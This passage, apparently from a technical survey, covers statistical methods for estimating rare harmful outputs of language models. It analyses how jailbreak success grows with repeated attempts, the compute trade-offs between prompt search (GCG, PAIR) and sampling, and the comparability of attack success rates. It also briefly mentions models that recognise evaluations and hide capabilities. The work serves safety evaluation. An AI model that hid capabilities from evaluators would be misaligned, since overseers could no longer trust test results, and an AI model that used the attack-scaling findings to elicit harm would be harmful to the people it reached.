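If severity has a known maximum, the band also bounds CVaR and expectiles. As with the DKW band, the evaluator gets these bounds by moving as much probability as the band allows to the top of the scale. In the running example, the bound on CVaR at 0.99 stays at 1 until the evaluator has sampled about 97,000 outputs. With a million outputs in which each severity occurs as often as expected, the bound is 0.67 for CVaR, whose true value is 0.44, and 0.35 for the expectile, whose true value is 0.228.

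On a scale with four levels, three betting games work much better. The evaluator runs one for each exceedance probability and allows each a third of the 5% error. These are the upper bounds on CVaR, with each gambler's money spread over many possible bets (a Beta(½, ½) mixture):

| Outputs | Fixed size, three Clopper–Pearson limits | Three betting games | Band for all quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
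| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

With 100,000 outputs, letting the evaluator stop at any time therefore loosens the bound only slightly, unless the evaluator also wants a bound at every possible severity.

A tester who sets a maximum sample size can use narrower intervals than confidence sequences with no maximum. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) derives intervals for averages that allow constant checking between a chosen starting size and the maximum. These intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, which makes them risky for harms so rare that the sample contains only a few.

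### Letting earlier results choose the next test

The betting game requires only that each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far, so the tests don't have to be independent. When the search adapts, importance weights can make each bet fair.

Suppose the search draws its next input from a distribution that depends on earlier results, and the tester records the probability of that draw. Let w be the importance weight, h be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and θ be the failure rate in the reference distribution. Whatever has happened before, the average of wh is θ, so the error wh − θ averages zero. The running total of these errors is a martingale, and the gambler can use the factor

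1 + λ(θ − wh).

The same argument works for any exceedance probability if h is 1 whenever severity is above the chosen level.

When weights can be large, bets must be small, so ruling out a given failure rate takes more outputs. If no weight can exceed W, the largest safe bet is 1/(W − θ), and a run without failures must be about W times as long as the rule of three requires. For example, a search that draws half its inputs from the reference distribution has weights of at most 2, so it needs 5,990 outputs without a failure to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

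In the search of families A and B, suppose the team chooses A with probability 10% on each query. After 1,000 queries with 270 failures in B and none in A, the game gives an upper limit of about 3.0%. The failures in B barely affect this limit because their weights are small. The limit remains valid if the team changes the probabilities as it learns, provided the probability of choosing A never falls below 10%. But the true rate is 0.08%, so a valid interval can be too wide to be useful.

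### Whole distributions from another rule's records

Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. They use records of decisions made under one rule to predict the results of following another. Here, the search supplies the records, and the reference distribution corresponds to the other rule.

Until recently, most of this work estimated only averages. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) estimates the whole distribution function from the weighted outcomes. It computes a confidence interval at each of several chosen points and joins the intervals into a band, using the fact that a distribution function never decreases. Like the DKW band, this band bounds CVaR, quantiles, the variance and other measures all at once.

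*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the largest error in a weighted distribution function. Multiplying that error by a constant bounds the error in a risk measure. For CVaR at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, the constant is 100, which makes the bound very loose. Even if no weight exceeds 2, guaranteeing CVaR to within 0.1 could take about 70 million outputs. Quantiles have no such constant, because a tiny change in the distribution function can move a quantile a long way.

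Huang and colleagues also tested a way to reduce random error by predicting each outcome with a model, then using the weighted data to correct the predictions. On one of two datasets in their main comparison, this method needed about a tenth as much data as weighting alone. On the other, it did worse in small samples because the predictions were poor. An AI evaluator could try the same method, using a model that predicts severity from the prompt and takes little compute to run. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the approach to sequences of decisions.

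The guarantees from both 2021 papers assume independent runs and a sample size fixed in advance. Choices within a run can depend on earlier steps in that run, but the runs are no longer independent if a red team uses what it learned in one conversation to guide the next.

Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) remove both restrictions in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*. Their band for the weighted distribution function is valid at every sample size, even when the search adapts to each result and the weights have no known limit. Every input that users might send must still have some chance of being selected. This rules out searches that always pick the option with the highest score, but allows Thompson sampling if the tester can calculate its selection probabilities.

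The system under test also has to stay the same. If a developer patches the model in response to failures, the interval describes an average over the versions tested, which may differ from the released version.

### When nobody recorded the probabilities

Without recorded probabilities, a tester can still make a valid statement about the search itself. Each test has some probability, given everything that has happened before it, of producing an output that exceeds a given severity. *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity* (Mineiro and Howard, 2023) estimates the average of these probabilities over all the tests so far. Its band allows each test to depend on the past in any way.

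They call their bounds "always valid and sometimes trivial". For some sequences of scores, no method can guarantee a narrow band at every severity, however many tests are run. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that the width of its own band at a given severity depends on the new scores that fall between the nearest earlier scores on either side. Each such score adds to the uncertainty at that severity.

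When scores are independent and come from a continuous distribution, this happens at most about 40 times in 10,000 tests. An adversary could make it happen every time, which would make the band useless at that severity. An attack that slowly pushes its scores towards a target could have a similar effect.

Neither problem arises on a four-level scale, where the tester needs only three exceedance probabilities and can use a separate martingale bound for each. For finer scales, Hultberg and colleagues' band has the advantage of depending only on the order of the scores, so respacing the severity levels doesn't change it, though it can change Mineiro and Howard's band.

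These bands don't describe ordinary users. Like the fuzzing estimates, they also don't predict the result of the next attempt in a search that is improving. Both papers also have versions that use importance weights, which again require recorded probabilities.

### Sequential evaluation of a language model

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) presents a method for estimating a model's average accuracy on a fixed benchmark from as few questions as possible. The method uses earlier models' results on the same questions to predict whether the new model will answer each one correctly. It draws a question with known probability, observes the answer, updates the predictions and chooses new probabilities for the next draw. It stops when the confidence sequence for the average accuracy is as narrow as a target width, set between 5 and 15 percentage points.

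The experiments compared two ways to build the confidence sequence. One uses a betting game, and the other uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the predictions explain the answers than a candidate accuracy does. The data were 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and simulated answers from five invented models with average accuracies from 16% to 94%. Each model had eight simulated sets of answers, and the procedure was run twice on each set.

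No rule for choosing questions was best for all five models, but choosing every question with equal probability was competitive for all five when combined with the betting game. In a separate experiment, the betting game did much worse with adaptive choices than with equal probabilities, even though the method was given the true chance of a correct answer to each question.

The reason is again that large weights limit the size of bets. When all questions are equally likely, the largest upward bet against a candidate accuracy of 50% is 0.67. If some questions have only a twentieth of that probability, the largest bet falls to 0.049, about 14 times smaller. An adaptive rule therefore has to gain enough information from the questions it samples most often to make up for much smaller bets.

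Hsu and Shekhar checked only 200 or 400 candidate accuracies to save computation. They warn that this shortcut doesn't guarantee 95% coverage in general. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare harms, since an interval 5 percentage points wide can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

### Searching first, then estimating on fresh draws

The simplest remedy is to separate the search from the estimate. A red team searches however it likes, then freezes what it has found. The evaluator bases the estimate on new draws not used in the search. Given the frozen result, these draws are independent, so the ordinary intervals apply.

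The meaning of the estimate depends on what the team freezes. If the team freezes a list of prompts and samples new outputs, the estimate measures how often those prompts cause failures. To estimate the failures users encounter in a category of request, the team has to freeze a rule that recognises the category and apply it to fresh traffic.

Suppose a search finds family B. Under the rule, 0.1% of new traffic belongs to B, and the evaluator tests 300 new requests from B and 2,700 from the rest. A typical result is 90 failures in B and one elsewhere. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives a failure rate of about 0.07%, with an upper limit of 0.24%, compared with 27% from the search alone.

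A plain random sample of 3,000 requests with two failures would have given an upper limit of 0.21%, so knowing about B hasn't improved the limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rest of the traffic, where the rule of three still applies. Even with no failures in those 2,700 requests, the limit would have been at least about 0.11%. The search does give the developer a much better estimate of how dangerous B is, which would help them decide what to fix.

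The evaluator should also keep related material on one side of the split. If variants of the same seed prompt appear in both the search and the estimate, the new draws aren't independent of the search. Dividing the data by seed, user or conversation avoids this.

### Repeated cycles of testing and repair

Most developers test a model, repair it and test again. A test set loses its value quickly if they reuse it.

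Suppose 3,000 random prompts expose three failures. The developer trains the model to refuse those three prompts and runs the same set again. The model now has no failures, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the training didn't affect the model's responses to other dangerous prompts, the true rate has hardly changed, and a new set of 3,000 would probably expose about three more failures. The old prompts are still useful for checking that known failures haven't come back.

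Using a new test set for each cycle solves this problem, but the decision to stop still depends on the results. If the developer releases the first model that passes, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a model that should fail, the chance of a false claim over ten cycles can reach 40%. Limiting the chance of error to 0.5% in each cycle keeps the total below 5%. A claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% then needs about 5,300 outputs without a failure in the final cycle, instead of 3,000.

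A developer who doesn't know how many cycles there will be can allow an error of 5%/(k(k + 1)) in cycle k, since these errors add up to at most 5% however long the process continues. The number of clean outputs needed rises from about 3,690 in the first cycle to 7,690 in the tenth.

Reusing a test set is safe if each result reveals very little. Suppose an independent tester keeps the prompts secret and reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops at the first pass or after ten attempts. Every failed attempt produces the same message, so the developer's next model can't depend on which prompts caused the failures. There are at most ten models to allow for, and one secret set of about 5,300 prompts is enough for all of them. However, the developer has to find the faults some other way.

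### What each method repairs

The table covers four of the five faults of adaptive search. None of these methods corrects judge errors. Correcting them requires human labels for outputs from the same stage of testing.

| Method | Stopping | Selection | Dependence | Changed population | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence sequences for independent draws (Howard and Ramdas) | Yes | Only the choice of quantile | No | No | Tests must be random draws from the reference distribution |
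| Weighted distributions at a fixed sample size (Chandak and colleagues, Huang and colleagues) | No | Only the choice of risk measure | No | Yes | The search can't learn from one run to the next |
| Weighted confidence sequences (Waudby-Smith and colleagues) | Yes | The choice of tests, but not of the worst-looking family | Yes | Yes | Needs recorded probabilities, and large weights make intervals wide |
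| Unweighted bands for dependent data (Mineiro and Howard, Hultberg and colleagues) | Yes | Only the choice of severity level | Yes | No | Describes the search's own tests, not users |
| Search, then a fixed number of fresh independent draws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the draws represent users | Needs new data each cycle and can miss very rare harms |

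## Measuring risk from an attacker who searches

Random samples of traffic measure how often ordinary users will run into a failure, but they are a poor guide to what happens when someone spends a week trying to cause one. An attacker who adapts doesn't sample from traffic, so the tester needs a population of searches instead of prompts.

### Severity within an attack budget

The tester defines that population by specifying a searcher and an attack budget. The searcher is a program or team with stated tools, access and goals, and the budget is the number of attempts it may make. The tester measures the highest severity score reached in each complete search. This score varies between searches because the searcher's attempts and the model's outputs both involve randomness. Its quantiles, CVaR and expectiles have their usual definitions, with a whole search in place of a single output.

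The simplest searcher draws independent outputs from the reference distribution and keeps the worst. In the running example, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance of reaching severity 1.0 | Median of the worst severity | 0.95-quantile of the worst severity | Average worst severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
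| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Tail-aware Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attacker's objective as the average severity of the worst of N outputs from one prompt. When the outputs are independent, this average is a distortion risk measure with g(u) = 1 − (1 − u)^N, which is coherent because g is concave. An evaluator can calculate it from the exceedance probabilities without running a search.

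When a searcher learns from its results, the tester has to run complete searches, each from scratch, and count each one as a single draw. Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial must use a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

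The red team that found 60 failures in 3,000 attempts counts as one search. With 59 independent searches, the worst result is a 95% upper confidence bound on the 0.95-quantile, just as it would be with 59 independent outputs. If none gets past severity 0.6, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such searches would get no further. At 3,000 attempts each, the searches take 177,000 attempts, which is feasible for a computer program but hardly for human teams. With five teams, the worst result bounds only the 0.55-quantile, little more than the median.

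If all 59 searches have the same harmful goal, the bound covers only that goal. To cover a list of goals, the tester can pick one from the list at random for each search.

The bound also does not apply to a stronger searcher, such as one with a larger budget, a better attacking model or a technique published later. A bound for a strong searcher does not automatically cover a weaker one either, because the weaker one might look in places that the strong one ignores.

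### Why a small average can hide a steep rise

Complete searches take a lot of resources, so evaluators would like to predict the results of large searches from small ones. This is easiest when an attacker repeats the same request without learning from earlier attempts. Only the number of attempts grows in this case, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast how risk grows with the number of different queries.

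Let θ be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N, so across many requests

success within N attempts = 1 − average of (1 − θ)^N.

Suppose θ varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^N only changes β to β + N, so the average is a ratio of two normalising constants:

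average of (1 − θ)^N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. For whole numbers of attempts, this equals the product

[β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)].

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails if all the earlier ones did. The factors rise towards 1 because the requests left after many failed attempts are mostly the hard ones. For large N, the product is close to a constant times N^(−α).

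The table shows four systems where the first attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average:

| How success varies between requests | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

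An evaluator who tries each request once can't tell these systems apart, although the risk from a persistent attacker ranges from 1% to near certainty.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law doesn't require a beta distribution. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N. They prove that the average of this chance across requests falls as N^(−b) when the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1), and that, under mild conditions, no other kind of density gives this result. The forecast for a large budget therefore depends on requests for which attempts almost never succeed, which are the hardest to measure.

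Their data also show where an ordinary beta distribution fits badly. On most models, even the easiest request had a success rate well below 1, such as 0.01 or 0.1, so they had to add a parameter for the maximum success rate. Llama 3 8B didn't follow a power law because every request succeeded within the budget, which left no very hard requests to slow the rise in the overall success rate.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

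Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the beta model into a forecasting method called SABER. It makes n attempts at each request, estimates α by maximum likelihood and predicts

success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − success within n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 75% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.37. Ten times as many attempts would multiply the remaining 25% by 10^(−0.37), or 0.43, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 89%. A smaller α means the success rate grows more slowly, although the paper states the opposite at one point, contradicting its own formula.

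Feng and colleagues tested three attack programs against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on 159 harmful requests, using two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true success rates, then forecast success at 1,000 attempts from random samples of 100. Their forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline.

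The baseline is weak because it treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so its estimate is bound to be too low. In six of the 12 combinations, the true rate was above 97%, which left little room for error. In the other six, SABER's average error was 2.5 percentage points and the baseline's was 17.3. SABER also did better than an earlier approach that fits a line to the success curve.

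SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety estimate than overestimating. The true rates at 1,000 attempts were all above 72%, so the experiments don't show how well SABER works on a model that resists most attacks. Feng and colleagues also did not test the most expensive frontier models.

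The experiments show that a program that does better on one attempt can do worse over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions give the program ADV-LLM an average success rate of 27% per attempt, compared with 15% for a simpler program. The simpler program had pulled ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

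The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. It implies that every request will eventually succeed, but some may be impossible for a given attacker. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula in which success levels off below 100%. This ceiling is hard to estimate because, after a hundred failed attempts, an evaluator can't tell an impossible request from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The ceiling matters little for a tenfold extrapolation but could largely determine a forecast for a million attempts.

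SABER's confidence interval allows for error in α but treats the success rate at n attempts as exact. If the 159 requests are a sample from a wider set, a 75% success rate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, which the interval does not include. Testing more requests would help more than making extra attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

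### Searching for prompts or sampling more outputs

The SABER formula doesn't apply to an attacker whose chance of success rises as the search goes on. Such an attacker has to divide the budget between improving a prompt and drawing outputs from it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), a later version of Beyer and colleagues' study, measured this trade-off with five prompt-search programs, four open models and 100 harmful requests. The severity of a run was the highest score a judge gave any of its outputs.

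Beyer and colleagues found that one step of prompt search took 35 to 392 times as much computing as drawing one more output. The programs normally search for a long time and then draw a single output. Searching for less time and drawing 100 to 200 outputs reached the same severity with the least computing, sometimes a hundredth of what the normal method used. With equal computing, drawing more outputs raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. For higher target severities, the best number of outputs was near 500, the most they tried, so the optimum may be higher.

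The number of outputs also changed which model looked safer. After a search by the program GCG, attacks with one output per request succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of those to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 outputs per request, they succeeded on 87% and 79%, respectively.

Much of the benefit of searching came from making more attempts. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found better prompts as a run continued. Even GCG mainly reduced refusals, and the answers it got were about as harmful late in the search as at the start. This partly fills a gap left by CART, which did not compare learning from results with simply making more attempts.

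Prompt search still raised the success rate. Without it, sampling 1,000 outputs per request succeeded on 65% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, while sampling 50 outputs after a 250-step search succeeded on 84%. But if each step took as much computing as 92 outputs, the figure for GCG's usual version, the search took about 23 times as much computing as the 1,000 outputs.

All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the best balance may differ for larger ones. Beyer and colleagues checked some of the judge's scores against human labels. But a tester who reports the worst output of each search should have people read all of those outputs, because some will be false alarms.

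### When attack success rates are comparable

Published success rates come from tests that allow very different numbers of attempts per request, ranging from one to 10,000 among the methods listed in the earlier version of Beyer and colleagues' paper. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, therefore have no sound basis.

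A comparison of attack success rates must meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its own quantity accurately. Stating the quantity requires defining success and specifying a distribution of harmful requests, the attacker's resources, and a rule for combining attempts. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

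Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for GCG. The new method sampled 392 outputs per request and counted as a success if any of them worked, while GCG sampled one output after its search. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

Whether the comparison was unfair to GCG depends on whether the budget is measured in outputs or computing. The new method had 392 times as many outputs as GCG. But GCG also took 500 search steps. If each step uses as much computing as 92 outputs, the search would use as much as 46,000 outputs, over 100 times the new method's share. The number of outputs matters more for an attacker who uses a commercial service that blocks suspicious accounts, and computing matters more for one who runs an open model on rented hardware.

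Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 attack methods with a baseline of making each request once. The baseline succeeded on 31% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues made each request 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, at least one answer was judged a success on 83% of requests. The best of the 17 methods had succeeded on 88% and many on less than 60%, although the judges in the two evaluations were not identical.

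In a related experiment with 100 requests, changing the model's randomness left the average success rate per attempt near 20%, except at the highest settings. The share of requests that succeeded within 49 attempts rose because more requests had a small chance of success on each attempt instead of almost none. The same effect appears in the table of four systems, where the average success rate stays fixed while the spread of rates across requests changes.

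Chouldechova and colleagues give examples of invalid measurement involving both the requests and the judge. One of the "harmful" requests used by Chu and colleagues was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also examined ten requests about political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. A high attack success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

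A judge can also make two equally risky models appear to differ, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose half of all attacks succeed on each model. If the judge catches 90% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, the measured success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both. In a real example, one judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another gave 64% and 36%.

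The two conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but some comparisons that fail them are still informative. More attempts cannot lower a success rate, so if one method does better with a single attempt than another does with 50, it would also do better when both have 50, provided the judge treats them alike. Researchers who log every attempt can recalculate both rates at a common budget. Many benchmarks use a handwritten list of requests that was not sampled from a wider distribution. A comparison on such a list can still be valid if the conclusion is limited to those requests.

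### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur asks how far a single result should change someone's mind about whether a model is safe. The calculation compares an elevated harm rate, pᵤ, with an acceptable one, pₛ. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the odds of the elevated rate are multiplied by

[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ.

For 520 prompts, with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the result is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the elevated one a probability of 44% instead of 50%. In units of information, this is 0.375 bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. To reduce the odds by a factor of 1/τ, the tester needs

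n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)].

If the acceptable rate is always half the elevated rate, a tenfold reduction takes 458 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest change that a result can produce within a fixed budget.

The choice of a halved rate has a limited effect. Comparing 0.1% with zero instead of 0.05% doubles the evidence from 520 clean prompts, but only to 0.75 bits.

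Kaur applied similar calculations to eight test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least 299 prompts, which is enough to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5% if the true failure rate is 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would show no failures 59% of the time. None of the eight suites has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% between two models, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

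The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite. Kaur assumes the harm rates, and two of the suites don't measure harm rates at all. XSTest measures refusals of safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Many suites also contain groups of similar prompts, so they provide less evidence than their size implies. The audit is good evidence that the suites are too small to measure rare harms, but not good evidence of which suite is best.

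One of Kaur's main findings is that, at an elevated harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. It is easy to miss that both results favour safety. The elevated rate predicts about five failures and the acceptable rate between two and three, so a single failure is also evidence for the acceptable rate. With 520 prompts, one failure counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%.

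### Why the gap between elicitation rates matters

For adaptive search, Kaur replaces the harm rates with two elicitation rates: q₁ is the chance that a complete campaign finds the harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀ is the chance that it does if the model's risk is acceptable. A campaign that doesn't find the harm multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), and one that finds it multiplies them by q₁/q₀.

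| Campaign | Odds after finding nothing | Odds after a success |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.1 | 9 times lower | 9 times higher |
| q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.85 | 1.5 times lower | 1.06 times higher |
| q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.9 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

All three campaigns succeed 90% of the time against dangerous models, but the third gives no information about whether the model is dangerous. One failed campaign of the first type provides 3.17 bits, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Five failed campaigns of the second type provide 2.92 bits.

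These rates are illustrative, and real ones are difficult to measure. To estimate q₁, the red team has to test its procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. To estimate q₀, it needs models known to be acceptable, which are harder to identify. Suppose the team succeeds in ten out of ten campaigns against the first kind and none out of ten against the second. The 95% lower limit for q₁ is 74%, and the 95% upper limit for q₀ is 26%. With those values, finding nothing lowers the odds that the model has the dangerous capability by a factor of only 2.9. The factor would be smaller if the model under test recognises evaluations and hides a capability that the reference model doesn't hide.

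Repeated campaigns may also all miss the same faults. Five independent failures of the first type would lower the odds by a factor of about 59,000. But if 2% of dangerous models have a fault that no team of this kind would find, and q₁ is still 0.9 overall, five failures would lower the odds by a factor of only about 30, and more campaigns of the same kind would add very little.

The calculation also allows only two possible success rates. Without that assumption, five failed campaigns give a 95% upper limit of 45% on the searcher's chance of success. This is a much weaker conclusion, but the tester doesn't need to know q₁ or q₀ to reach it.

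### Failures as proof that harm is possible

Some red teams report failures without estimating their probability. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof" and exclude it from their criticism. It works well when the question is whether a model can do something at all, because one checked and reproduced failure refutes the claim that it can't, regardless of how the team searched or when it stopped. In Kaur's version of this argument, if a procedure has a 1% chance of producing such a finding by mistake, the finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. Finding no failures barely changes those odds, because a capable model that rarely fails would usually produce the same result.

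The reply is that developers still need to know how often failures occur to make decisions. A model that picks its words at random could produce a vast range of texts, so a proof that harm is possible may not distinguish one model from another. The tree search described earlier found harmful outputs whose proven probability was below 10⁻³⁰, which is no reason to withhold a model. A developer with 60 confirmed failures and time to fix ten needs to know which ones people are likely to reach. Developers deciding whether to release a model also weigh the harm it might do against the harm of delay. Kaur shows that someone who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, should require the odds of danger to fall to one in 100. This takes 915 clean prompts for an elevated harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

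Red teams can supply useful frequencies without a reference distribution of users. They can report how many attempts each failure took to find, how many independent searches found it, and how often the saved prompt works when rerun. The last figure matters most if the prompt becomes public, because other attackers can then skip the search. If a prompt took 3,000 attempts to find but works 30% of the time, the next attacker would need only three or four attempts on average.
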